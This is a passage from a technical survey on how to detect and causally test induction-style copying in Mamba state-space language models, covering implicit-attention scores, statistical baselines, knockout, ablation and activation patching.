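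Even a transformer can fail this first check. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) gave repeated random blocks to a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer with full attention. With 1,024-token blocks, the loss on the second copy was 13.8 nats, worse than a uniform guess, even though the whole text was well within the model's training length. If Mamba fails at some length, there is little point in looking for the mechanism at that length.

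A search in Mamba should cover every layer. As with Gu and Dao's two-layer Mamba, a correct output doesn't show which layer is responsible, and transformers are little guide to where to look. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of small models with feed-forward layers, but in transformers with 24 and 40 layers, most of them formed before the halfway point.

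### The score on A B C A B C

The earlier example extends to a repeated block, such as the text A B C A B C, where T = 3. The decay is still 0.9, the keys still encode the previous token, and the queries still encode the current one. The queries at positions 4, 5 and 6 match the keys at positions 2, 3 and 4. Each match has a weight of 0.81, and every other entry in these rows is zero. All of the weight is at i−T+1, so α gives an induction score of 1.0.

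Including the short convolution, with the earlier filter of 0.8 for the current token and 0.2 for the previous one, lowers the induction score from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises the same-token score from 0 to 0.2. Counting the two positions together as a band brings the induction score back to 1.0.

| Matrix | i−T+1 (induction) | i−T (same token) | Band of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| With the filter 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
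| With the filter 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In the last row, where the filter is reversed, neither the band nor α shows the failure, which is a reason to be careful with bands. A band is good for finding a match between the current token and its earlier occurrence, but whether the layer then retrieves the *next* token depends on how H divides the weight inside the band.

### Adjusting the score for Mamba

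The usual convolution filter covers four tokens, so a band may need up to four positions, and it has to extend in the correct direction. In H, a single match spreads its weight to the left, because the value at the matched position includes the tokens before it. In α, the band has to extend to the right, because the convolution can move a token's value up to three positions later. The value of the token at i−T+1 can therefore be in any column from i−T+1 to i−T+4.

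Shifting the target often makes the band unnecessary. A channel's filter is the same for every text, so its weights need to be looked up only once. If the largest weight belongs to the token s steps back, the target in α becomes i−T+1+s. In the example with the reversed filter, s = 1 and the shifted target is i−T+2, where α has no weight, so the search correctly rejects the channel. Such shifts matter in practice, because intervention studies have found that trained Mamba models store information about a token one position late.

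Absolute values are necessary because the entries of α can be negative. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) stress in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* that the architecture does not guarantee positive entries. Suppose a row contains 0.5 at the target, −0.4 at one other position and 0.1 at another. The entries sum to 0.2, so dividing by the plain sum would give the target a share of 250 per cent. With absolute values, its share is 50 per cent. The sign is still worth recording separately.

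A row whose entries are all near zero can also have a perfect share at the target while contributing almost nothing, and the share is undefined for a row of zeros. Summing the target weights over all rows and dividing by the rows' total weight gives larger rows more influence. Using H instead of α also accounts for channels whose gate is closed.

The first token can distort the shares in another way. Nguyen and colleagues prove, for a simplified Mamba in which all channels have the same step size and decay, that under certain conditions nearly all tokens' vectors converge on the first token's direction or its opposite. The proof leaves out the convolution and the gate, but in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a pretrained Mamba-1, they found that concentration on the first token increased with depth and dominated in the later layers. A channel in a later layer could therefore match prefixes reliably and still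 have a low induction score, because most of its weight is on the first position. The procedure starts with a filler token so that one can compute the shares with and without the first position. A channel whose score is high only without it remains a candidate.

The decay makes the baseline necessary. For example, a channel might have a decay of 0.9 and match every token equally well. At position 75 in a text with T = 50, an even spread would give each position about 1.3 per cent of the weight. With the decay, the previous token gets 9 per cent and the induction target, 49 steps back, gets only 0.06 per cent. A measured share of 1 per cent at the target would be below the uniform level but about 17 times what the decay alone would give. With a short block, recency alone can lift the target above the uniform level, so a comparison with that level can overstate the match.

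Measuring the score at the same distance in text without repeats corrects for this in each channel. It helps to change only the first block and keep the second, because the current token and its close neighbours then stay the same, as does most of what determines the gate and the step size. Deeper layers may still differ between the two texts, because their inputs can already contain information about the repeat. The baseline doesn't help with the previous-token score, which doesn't depend on repetition, but that score can be compared with a bound. In a long row with equal matches and a constant decay a, the previous token's share is a(1−a), which is at most a quarter, so a higher score suggests something other than decay.

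### How high is high enough

Transformer studies mostly use a fixed threshold. Godey and Artzi count every head with an induction score above 0.3 as an induction head. *What Survives the Reset* uses the same threshold for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads. The speech paper takes the k highest-scoring heads instead. This avoids the threshold but returns k heads even from a model that has no induction.

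Fixed thresholds can mislead even for attention. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) simulated random attention to find how large a weight must be to stand out at the 1 per cent level. The cutoff was 0.16 for a context of 16 tokens, 0.35 for 8 tokens and 0.72 for 4 tokens. A fixed threshold of 0.3 would therefore let through chance results in the two shorter contexts. The simulation draws random weights that add up to 1 and favour no position. This is a reasonable null model for softmax attention but a poor one for Mamba, where the decay favours recent tokens by an amount that differs between channels and texts.

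The 0.3 threshold has no particular meaning for Mamba. A channel can perform the match and still fall below it, because the convolution can take a fifth of the weight off the target, as in the example, or because the limited state may spread an imperfect stripe over several wrong tokens. A channel could also exceed 0.3 on short blocks through recency alone.

Testing many channels also produces false positives. In the 370-million-parameter Mamba-1, about 980 of the 98,304 channels will pass a test at the 1 per cent level by chance. In a Mamba-2 of the same size, about 15 of the 1,536 heads will. The simplest correction divides the desired error rate by the number of tests. For a 5 per cent error rate, each Mamba-1 channel must then reach a probability of about 5 in 10 million, and estimating probabilities that small takes a very large number of control texts.

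A more practical method is to run the entire search a hundred times on sets of text without repeats and record the highest score in the model each time. A channel in the real search passes only if its score beats at least 95 of those hundred maxima. This also accounts for the channels not being independent. All channels in a Mamba-1 layer share B and C, so 500 high scores in one layer may well come from one mechanism. Channels that pass should be measured again on fresh random blocks, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

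The number of heads above a threshold is also a bad measure of how well a model copies. Godey and Artzi added a separate output component to their transformers that predicts a token by pointing to an earlier position. With blocks of 64 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary ones, but they copied better. They could copy through the added component, so they needed fewer induction heads. Mamba may have other ways to copy too, including through many channels that each contribute too little to pass any threshold.

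### Matching and copying

A layer with a high induction score reads from the right place, but it doesn't necessarily raise the probability of the right token. In transformers, the two depend on different weights, which *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes as two circuits. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream. In Mamba, B, C and Δ do the matching, while the convolution, the gate and the output projection shape what the layer writes.

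Olsson and colleagues gave each transformer head one score for prefix matching and another for copying. Heads with a positive matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and the correlation was stronger among heads with the highest matching scores. So, at least in a transformer, a head that matches prefixes well probably also copies, but a high matching score doesn't prove that a particular head does.

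Chen and colleagues compared a probe for matching alone with a probe for the whole head. Their method estimates which training texts strengthen an induction head by calculating how a probe of the head would change if a given text had more weight in training. The matching-only probe measures whether the head attends to the right position. The full probe measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. They used each probe to select influential training texts for small Pythia models, then changed the training data accordingly. The texts selected with the full probe had the larger effect on induction.

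This evidence is indirect because it concerns the choice of training data, not the inspection of a finished model. Still, if only matching mattered, the simpler probe should have done equally well. In the same work, the matching score of a head in the smallest model rose during training along with the damage done by removing that head. For strong induction heads in transformers, this easily computed score is therefore a decent proxy for that damage. There is less reason to trust it in Mamba because of the convolution.

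The full probe has a counterpart for Mamba in the dot product that ALTI-Logit uses. For a group of channels in one layer, the direct effect on the score of a vocabulary item w at position i is

sᵢ(w) = Σ_d oᵢ[d] · (W_out[:,d] · u_w)

Here oᵢ[d] is the output of channel d after the gate and, in Mamba-2, after the normalisation. W_out[:,d] is the channel's column of the output projection, and u_w is again the output embedding of w. Replacing oᵢ[d] with H_d(i, i−T+1) times the target token's value in that channel isolates the part that comes from the induction target. The model normalises the residual stream again before computing its predictions, so one multiplies u_w by the learned weights of that final normalisation and treats its scale at each position as a constant.

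The copying score is then sᵢ for the correct next token minus the average sᵢ of the other tokens in the block. Subtracting the average matters because adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the prediction. Comparing against tokens from the block also prevents a layer from passing just because it raises the scores of all recent tokens.

In the formula, a Mamba-1 channel outputs a single number at each position, and the output projection always multiplies that number by the same column. The channel can therefore only move the residual stream along one fixed line, in either direction. It may raise the logit of "Potter" and lower that of "Granger", but it can't copy an arbitrary token. An attention head writes a vector with dozens of coordinates, so it makes sense to test a single head for copying. In Mamba-1, one can look for matching in single channels but has to look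 for copying in groups of them, for instance all the channels of a layer that passed the search. Mamba-2's heads of 64 or 128 channels are a natural unit for both.

A layer may have a low copying score because it retrieves the wrong token, or because it retrieves the right one in a form that later layers have to convert before it affects the prediction. The projection measures only a layer's direct effect on the output, so it is more reliable near the top of the model than in the middle. If a layer has a strong match but no direct effect, removing its contribution and checking whether the final prediction changes would show whether later layers depend on it.

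### What researchers have found in trained models

No one appears to have published induction scores computed from the implicit attention of a pretrained Mamba model, although everything needed to compute them has been available since 2024. Pitorro and Treviso came close by locating copying in one layer of each of their small models, but they had trained those models specifically to copy.

One obstacle is that many researchers regard the score as a property of attention. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) trained models to find the one earlier vector that correlates with the current one and output the vector after it. In transformers, the previous-token and induction scores rose to nearly 1 just as the loss dropped. For the other architectures, they compared only the prediction error, and they remark that these models have no attention weights to interpret as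 match probabilities. S4, two related models called H3 and Hyena, and a gated recurrent network all ended well above the transformers' error, even with 30 times as many training steps. They didn't test Mamba, whose implicit matrix would give weights to measure, though these aren't probabilities.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined induction in pretrained Mamba, mostly in the 130-million-parameter model. They computed the model's implicit attention and averaged it over heads, but used the result to weight hidden states, not to look for an induction stripe. To study induction, they fed the model repeated sequences and calculated the cosine similarity between its recurrent states at matching positions. The similarity was high, which they interpret as effective recognition of the repeated pattern.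 They add that induction in Mamba needs longer contexts than in transformers and grows stronger with repetition, citing the state's growing norm as a sign of this.

Similar states are weak evidence of induction, and the recurrence shows why. In the first layer, everything that enters the recurrence depends on the current token and the three before it. It is therefore the same in both copies, except for the first three tokens, where the convolution reaches back across the boundary. Leaving that small difference aside, the state at position p of the second copy is

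h_{T+p} = h_p + (Āₚ ⋯ Ā₁) h_T

The state at a given point in the second copy equals the state at the same point in the first copy, h_p, plus what remains of the state at the end of the first copy, h_T. With a decay of 0.9 per token, only 12 per cent of h_T is left after 20 tokens. If h_p and h_T are unrelated and about equally long, the cosine similarity between the states at matching points is then about 0.99. Any recurrence with a fading memory would produce this result, including S4, whose fixed mixing can't perform induction in a single layer.

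At position p of the second copy, the model has to predict token p+1, and this layer's state records that token only in what remains of h_T. That remainder is also the only difference between the two states. In the first layer, a similarity very close to 1 therefore means that the state has nearly lost the information the model would need for induction there. Deeper layers can behave differently because their inputs may already reflect the repeat, but a high similarity has no clear interpretation in them either.

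A token-to-token score avoids this problem because it includes C, which reads the state and does half of the matching. Cosine similarity between states doesn't involve C, so replacing a layer's C with random numbers would leave the similarity within that layer unchanged, even though the layer could no longer look anything up. The growing norm also has an alternative explanation, since a state that starts at zero gets longer as tokens accumulate, whether or not they repeat. A comparison with unrepeated text would separate the two explanations, but Mohan and colleagues don't describe one.

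Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found better evidence of retrieval by specific components, using multiple-choice questions instead of random tokens. The models had to connect the right answer to its letter. They removed layers and heads to find which ones mattered, then inspected the token-to-token maps of those. In both transformers and SSMs, they found a two-step arrangement. A "gather" head condenses each answer option into the vector at the option's last token, often a line break, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer reads these summaries and picks out the right one. In the SSMs, only a few heads among thousands did this.

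Two of their models were pure SSMs. Llamba-8B is a Mamba-2 model that its developers distilled from a Llama transformer, so it may have inherited the arrangement. Falcon-Mamba-7B is better evidence because it wasn't distilled from a transformer. Bick and colleagues also found that the maps of SSM heads are smoother than those of attention heads and don't shift sharply from one token to the next, so SSMs need more heads for the same performance. This is another reason to use a band in Mamba rather than a threshold that assumes sharp peaks.

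Bick and colleagues' finding conflicts with one by Arora and colleagues, who trained models of up to three layers on artificial recall tasks and concluded that transformers store associations between keys and values while SSMs retrieve directly. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since they studied large pretrained models on ordinary benchmarks. If they are right, a pretrained Mamba may not use the mechanism found in a small Mamba trained to copy.

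The repeated-block test could easily miss a gather-and-aggregate pair. Random tokens contain no answer options, line breaks or other boundaries for a gather head to respond to, and the aggregate head would read from the end of a segment instead of from i−T+1. Bick and colleagues also found that hybrid models trained from scratch perform the aggregate step in their attention layers, so a search of only their Mamba layers might find nothing even though the model as a whole retrieves well.

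## Testing a candidate by intervention

A channel with a high induction score puts much of its weight on the right earlier token, but the model's prediction may not depend on the channel. Later layers may not use its output or may cancel it, or another layer may supply the same token. Testing this requires removing the channel's contribution, letting all later layers recompute, and measuring how far the probability of the correct next token falls.

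The smallest such intervention removes one entry of the implicit attention matrix. Zeroing a channel removes its effect at every position. Patching replaces activations with those from a second text, and can show that certain channels are necessary for copying and sufficient to restore the copied token.

### Knocking out a pair of tokens

Knockout subtracts one token's contribution from the recurrence's output at one position:

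ŷᵢ = yᵢ − α(i,j) xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the value that enters the recurrence, after the short convolution and SiLU. In the A B C A example, the only non-zero entry in row 4 is α(4,2) = 0.81, so the output at the second A is 0.81x₂. Subtracting 0.81x₂ leaves zero, so the layer retrieves nothing.

The method comes from transformers, where one sets an attention score to −∞ before the softmax. The softmax then spreads the removed weight over the remaining tokens. In the earlier comparison, a softmax put 0.48 on B and about 0.17 on each of the other three tokens. After knockout, each of those three gets a third, so the head outputs the average of three wrong values. The measured damage includes the effect of the extra weight on those tokens. Mamba has no softmax, so knocking out one entry doesn't change the others.

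Deleting B from the text is a different test from knockout. The text becomes A C A, so C follows A, C's key encodes A, and the layer retrieves C with a weight of 0.9. In a real model, deletion also removes the decay at B and changes the convolution's output at the next three tokens. Knockout changes none of this and leaves B available to every other position.

Knocking out a position can leave some of its token's information in the output, because the convolution also feeds token j into the recurrence's inputs at the next three positions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) subtracted only the α term in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, and the model could often still refer to the removed token in copying and factual recall. With the 0.8 and 0.2 filter and no SiLU, if α(4,3) were 0.5 instead of zero, knocking out position 2 would leave 0.5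 × 0.2 = 0.1 of B in the output. It would also remove the first A's share of the input at position 2, which one may want to keep.

One can subtract token j's contribution exactly if removing the token means setting its value to zero before the convolution. One keeps the recorded Δ, B and C, recomputes the convolution and SiLU at positions j to j+3 without that token, multiplies each resulting difference by its entry of α, and subtracts the products. This compares two complete outputs, so it doesn't require dividing SiLU's output among tokens.

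Sharma and colleagues used a blunter method, replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of other text. This stops the leak, but it hides the token from all later positions, including those between the token and the position under study.

### Where Mamba moves facts

Knockout can still give clear results without correcting for the leak. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), Endy, Grosbard and colleagues set entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero in Falcon-Mamba-7B and three sizes each of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. For comparison, they applied attention knockout to three sizes of GPT-2, and later to Llama 3 and Mistral models. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models in the main comparison had completed correctly.

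For each prompt, they blocked a path into the last token across all channels, in nine consecutive layers at a time, then measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Path into the last token | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject ("Beats Music") | Clear drop in late-intermediate layers | Clear drop in late-intermediate layers | Clear drop in late-intermediate layers |
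| From the relation ("is owned by") | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Large drop in the earliest layers |
| From the last token itself | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect | Little effect |
| From the first token | Little effect | Little effect | Clear drop |

The subject path mattered most about 70 per cent of the way through the model. Sharma and colleagues had found nearly the same place with a blunter method. Hiding the subject at layers 43 to 48 of 64 reduced the probability of the correct answer. This agreement suggests that the leak weakened the knockout but did not create the pattern. The leak is a bigger problem for induction, where the test may concern one token and one layer. Finding no effect from zeroing a single entry is only weak evidence against a candidate.

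Large weights need testing because the tokens that receive them may have little effect on the model's answers. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that Falcon-Mamba's later layers concentrate on the first token, yet blocking that token's path to the last token had little effect on the answers.

The rise in the third row is harder to explain. When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They traced the effect to the last layer but did not explain it. The choice of prompts may partly explain the rise. The correct answer was already the model's top prediction on every prompt, so anything that made the model more confident in that prediction would raise its probability, even without adding information. A test for induction is therefore safer if it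 measures both the correct token's probability and its score relative to the other tokens in the block.

The number of layers in each knockout also matters. A nine-layer knockout covers 37.5 per cent of the layers in the smallest Mamba, and the smallest models were impaired much more than the large ones. Knockouts of fewer layers had weaker effects, but these were easier to trace to particular layers. A single-layer knockout can have little effect on a model that spreads retrieval over several layers.

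In a further experiment, they blocked the path from the subject to the last token in only some channels. They ranked the channels by their learned decay, leaving out Δ, and compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third. Blocking the slow third had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, while blocking the fast third did almost nothing. The result held for both versions of Mamba and for Falcon-Mamba.

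Endy and colleagues call the slow channels context-dependent and describe this analysis as correlational. Part of the result follows from the decay alone. Over eight tokens, a decay of 0.99 leaves 92 per cent of a value and a decay of 0.5 leaves 0.4 per cent, so the fast channels had little to remove. The experiment supports looking for long-range induction in slow channels, but it doesn't show which of those channels match content.

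### Removing channels

Ablation removes a channel's whole output. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Semantics* to study serial recall, the tendency to repeat what came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. They tested four transformers of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen) and three state-space or recurrent models: the 130-million-parameter Mamba, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B, which also contains local attention.

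Each prompt repeated one anchor token several times, with a run of random tokens after each occurrence, and ended with the anchor. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each token that had directly followed the anchor, averaged over 5,000 random prompts. All seven models favoured these tokens, but the probabilities were low. In Mamba, each one got about 1 per cent after three repetitions and less after further repetitions, because the probability was split among several tokens.

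To rank the channels of the state-space and recurrent models, they multiplied each channel's output by the gradient of the correct token's log-probability with respect to it, then averaged the absolute values over prompts:

s_c = mean |u_c · ∂ log p(y) / ∂u_c|

Here u_c is channel c's part of the block's update to the residual stream, and y is the correct successor. They zeroed the top 1, 5 or 10 per cent of channels and, for comparison, an equal number of random channels. The table gives the resulting fall in the average probability of the correct successors; negative numbers indicate a rise.

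| Model | Top-ranked channels: 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed | Random channels: 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.8% | 98.4% | 94.2% | −91.7% | 6.2% | 58.3% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 11.2% | 92.6% | 90.4% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| RecurrentGemma | −17.2% | 68.2% | 96.9% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 58.9% |

Removing the top-ranked 5 per cent of channels eliminated nearly all serial recall in the two pure SSMs, while removing a random 5 per cent reduced it only slightly. The results at 1 per cent are erratic. Removing random channels nearly doubled recall in Mamba, and in Falcon-Mamba it did more damage than removing the top-ranked ones. At 10 per cent, Mamba lost more than half of its recall even when the removed channels were random.

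In a second task, the model saw five short episodes that shared the anchor and had to complete one of them from a two-token cue. Removing the top 5 per cent of Mamba's channels reduced the signal by 64.1 per cent, while removing random channels reduced it by 27.3 per cent. The difference is in the same direction as in the first task but much smaller.

Bajaj and colleagues conclude that a small set of channels supports induction-style copying, without claiming that these channels are equivalent to induction heads. Their control matches the number of channels removed but not the size of their outputs. The ranking formula contains u_c, so it favours channels with large outputs, and removing those disturbs the residual stream more than removing average ones. The ranking also doesn't test for a match between tokens, so a channel needed for any prediction on random text would rank highly too.

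It also matters whether one zeroes a channel before or after the output projection, which mixes Mamba's channels. If u_c is a coordinate of the block's update after that projection, as the definition suggests, it combines every channel in the recurrence and has no implicit attention matrix of its own. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared a naive ablation of heads in GPT-2 small with a corrected one applied before the output projection, on a copying task similar to induction. The two sets of results were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and no head ranked among the five most important in both.

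The transformer results in the serial recall study were also modest. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, though usually only slightly more. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sharper contrast, in which zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while zeroing as many other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance, so even in transformers induction heads may not account for all of this ability.

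### Patching between two texts

Activation patching avoids zeros, which a model may never encounter in normal use, by taking replacement values from another text. Sharma and colleagues ran Mamba on a clean prompt about one person and on a corrupted prompt about another, so that the two had different correct answers. They then repeated the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run and calculated how much of the clean answer's probability came back:

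effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

An effect of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. For induction, the clean text is the repeated block, and the corrupted text is the search's baseline, which has a different first block. Copying a candidate channel's output from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that output is enough to restore the prediction. Copying the channel's output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the clean run's prediction depends on that channel.

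A large patching effect near the top of the model is weak evidence for a candidate, because the layers below have already computed the answer and the patch only copies it over. An SSM allows a more informative patch at the boundary between the two blocks. There, all the information the model still has about the first block is in its layers' states and the last few inputs to each convolution. Copying all of these from the clean run makes the rest of the corrupted run identical to the clean one. Copying only the candidate channels' states measures how much of the useful information those states hold. In a transformer, the same transfer would require copying the keys and values of every token in the block.

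Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, show why the choice of activation matters. They gave the 370-million-parameter Mamba sentences in which two of three named friends give an object to the third, whom the model has to name. Removing whole layers suggested that layers 0 and 39 were crucial. They then patched the inputs to the convolutions in all layers, which removed the relevant transfer between tokens, and restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was in every resulting set, but layer 0 was in only 18 per cent of them. Most of layer 0's contribution therefore came from processing each token at its own position. A search for induction needs this second kind of test, because induction moves information between positions.

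They also found that they could remove about half of the model's layers, one after another, with little loss of accuracy. A candidate may therefore take part in the task even if removing it does no damage, because other layers may make up for its absence.

### Controls

A drop in copying is informative only if comparable damage elsewhere causes a smaller drop. The most important comparison is with removing random channels whose combined output is as large as the candidates'. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches size in a simple way for transformer features, adding random features to a set until the norm of their combined contribution to the residual stream matches the target within a tolerance. In Mamba, the random channels should come from the same layers as the candidates, and the norm of their combined output should be measured after the output projection.

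Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show that this control can change a conclusion. They studied an image classifier that combines Mamba and attention blocks, replacing each block's output with its average. For comparison, they applied a perturbation of the same size at the same place, but with its channels shuffled. In the smallest model, the real ablation reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled one reduced it by almost exactly as much. Most of the loss therefore came from disturbing that position in the network, regardless of what the block had computed there. In DeiT-Small, a pure transformer, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the test can detect when a block's content matters.

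A single block may also look unimportant when removed because other blocks compensate. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals combined, far more than shuffled perturbations did. Mamba-1's channels probably have a similar problem, because several in a layer can retrieve the same token. It therefore makes sense to remove candidates as a group as well as one by one.

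Kousar and Zia also replaced Δ, B and C with averages from other images, which stops a block from selecting by content but leaves the rest intact. Selection by content accounted for 20 to 32 per cent of the Mamba blocks' joint contribution, mainly through B and C. The same intervention would be a suitable test for an induction candidate. A channel that matches tokens should lose its effect when C no longer depends on the text, while a channel that reads from a fixed distance should keep much of it.

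Two other controls test whether the damage is specific to copying. One measures the loss on an unrelated task, such as answering factual questions. The other measures it on text without repeats. Ordinary prose with few repeated phrases is better for this than random tokens, which the model can't predict even when intact. On random tokens, removing a channel that all prediction depends on would hardly raise the loss, so the channel would wrongly appear to be specific to repetition.

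Without such controls, ablation can seem to confirm almost any candidate. Mohan and colleagues used it to confirm the importance of activation subspaces in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, but they kept 668 of 768, which barely narrows the search. A candidate can also look better than it is on the texts used to select it, so the final test should use different texts. Huang did this for GPT-2 and compared the five best heads with 1,000 random draws. The heads' effect persisted on the new data.

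### The state sink and the problem of uniqueness

Even a well-controlled ablation doesn't show that the chosen channels are the only ones that perform the function. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) demonstrates this with the state sink, Mamba's counterpart to the attention sink. In an attention sink, a transformer puts a large share of its attention on the first token, as many transformers do. In a state sink, Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens such as the start-of-text token and line breaks. Since a large Δ overwrites the state, these tokens can act as resets.

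They used two methods to look for the Mamba-2 heads responsible. The first selected specialists, heads whose Δ responded to the start of the text but not to other boundary classes. The second selected the same number of heads with the highest activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set had 254 heads, and only 13 were in both. They silenced each set and measured the rise in loss, in nats, on the first eight tokens of the text and on predicting line breaks, then subtracted the rise caused by silencing random heads.

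| Heads silenced | 1.3B: start of text | 1.3B: line breaks | 2.7B: start of text | 2.7B: line breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest activation | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the shared heads | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activation without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

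Either of the first two rows alone would look like a successful localisation. The last two rows show that the shared heads don't explain the whole effect, because in every column at least one set still does more damage than random heads when the shared heads are left out. But both sets still have an effect without the shared heads only for line breaks in the larger model. In the smaller model, the specialists' effect comes from the 11 heads they share with the other set. The evidence for two separate, equally good circuits is therefore weaker than the nearly disjoint sets suggest, although it does rule out treating the specialists as the only location.

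The result also depends on what one perturbs. Jiang and Zhang selected the specialists by Δ, but interfering with Δ in those heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gap is large even though the interference was mild, since it left Mamba-2's learned bias in place. Silencing a head removes everything it does, including functions that the score never measured. For an induction candidate, knocking out only the matched entries is a more specific test than removing the whole head.

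The specialists also mattered for retrieval. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 and the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 passed all 30 trials of finding a fact in a 1,024-token text when intact, but failed them all without the specialists. Removing a random set of equal size did no harm in either model. When the researchers instead removed other units with large Δ activations, Mamba-2 still passed every trial, but Mamba-1 failed them all. The random control had therefore made Mamba-1's specialists seem unusually important, although other strongly active channels were just as necessary.

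Removing heads selected for their response to the start of a text destroys retrieval, even though they are not induction heads by any definition. Removing supposed induction channels could also break copying by disrupting how the model manages its state, so a loss of copying would not by itself show that the channels perform induction.

Jiang and Zhang recommend selecting a second set by a different method, then separately ablating the members unique to each set. For induction, one could rank channels once by induction score and once by their direct effect on the correct token. If only one of the ablations damages copying, the other method has probably added channels that don't matter. If both do, each method has found channels that copying depends on and the other method missed.

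## What interventions show about how Mamba recalls

Mamba can pair a token with its successor in two ways. The short convolution can combine them inside one layer, or an earlier layer can carry information about the first token to the second token's position, as a transformer's previous-token head does. Both methods give the same answers, but researchers can distinguish them by patching, which shows which layer and position hold the information at each stage.

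### Associative recall in small models

In associative recall, a model reads a list of key–value pairs and then one of the keys, and has to give that key's value. After A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the answer is 3. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models of seven architectures on lists of 32 pairs, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The architectures were attention, Mamba, DeltaNet, Based (which alternates convolutions with linear attention), BaseConv (which uses only convolutions), and the older H3 and Hyena.

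They then replaced the relevant key in the list with another token, which made the question unanswerable, and restored the original vector at a single position in the input to the second layer. If restoring the value's position recovers the answer, the first layer had attached the key to the value, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring the query's position recovers it, the first layer had already retrieved the answer. If restoring the key's position recovers it, the second layer performs the whole recall. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the largest models.

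| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

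Attention and Based solve the task, Mamba and DeltaNet come close, and the other three fail. Attention and Based recover completely at the value and not at all at the query, while Mamba and DeltaNet do the opposite. In Mamba, a single layer finds the answer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. Consistent with this, a one-layer Mamba answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the two-layer version, whereas one-layer attention failed.

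Direct retrieval describes where recall happens but not how the layer performs it. To find out how, Arora and colleagues first shortened Mamba's convolution filter. Models with a filter of two or more tokens learned the task, while those with a one-token filter or no convolution failed. They then corrupted the key again and restored the convolution's output at one position at a time. In one of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the convolution had moved the key's information to the value. In the other nine, it had moved the information to the *next key*, the token after the value. In the example, the pair C 3 therefore enters the state at F, where the filter covers F, 3 and C.

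A two-token filter can't reach from F back to C, so the models with that filter must have paired the tokens differently, perhaps at the value. The delay is therefore common but not necessary.

The third version of the paper counts this as induction after all, because one operation attaches the key to the value and another retrieves the pair. This removes much of the conflict with Bick and colleagues over direct retrieval.

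### Treecall, and Mamba without its convolution

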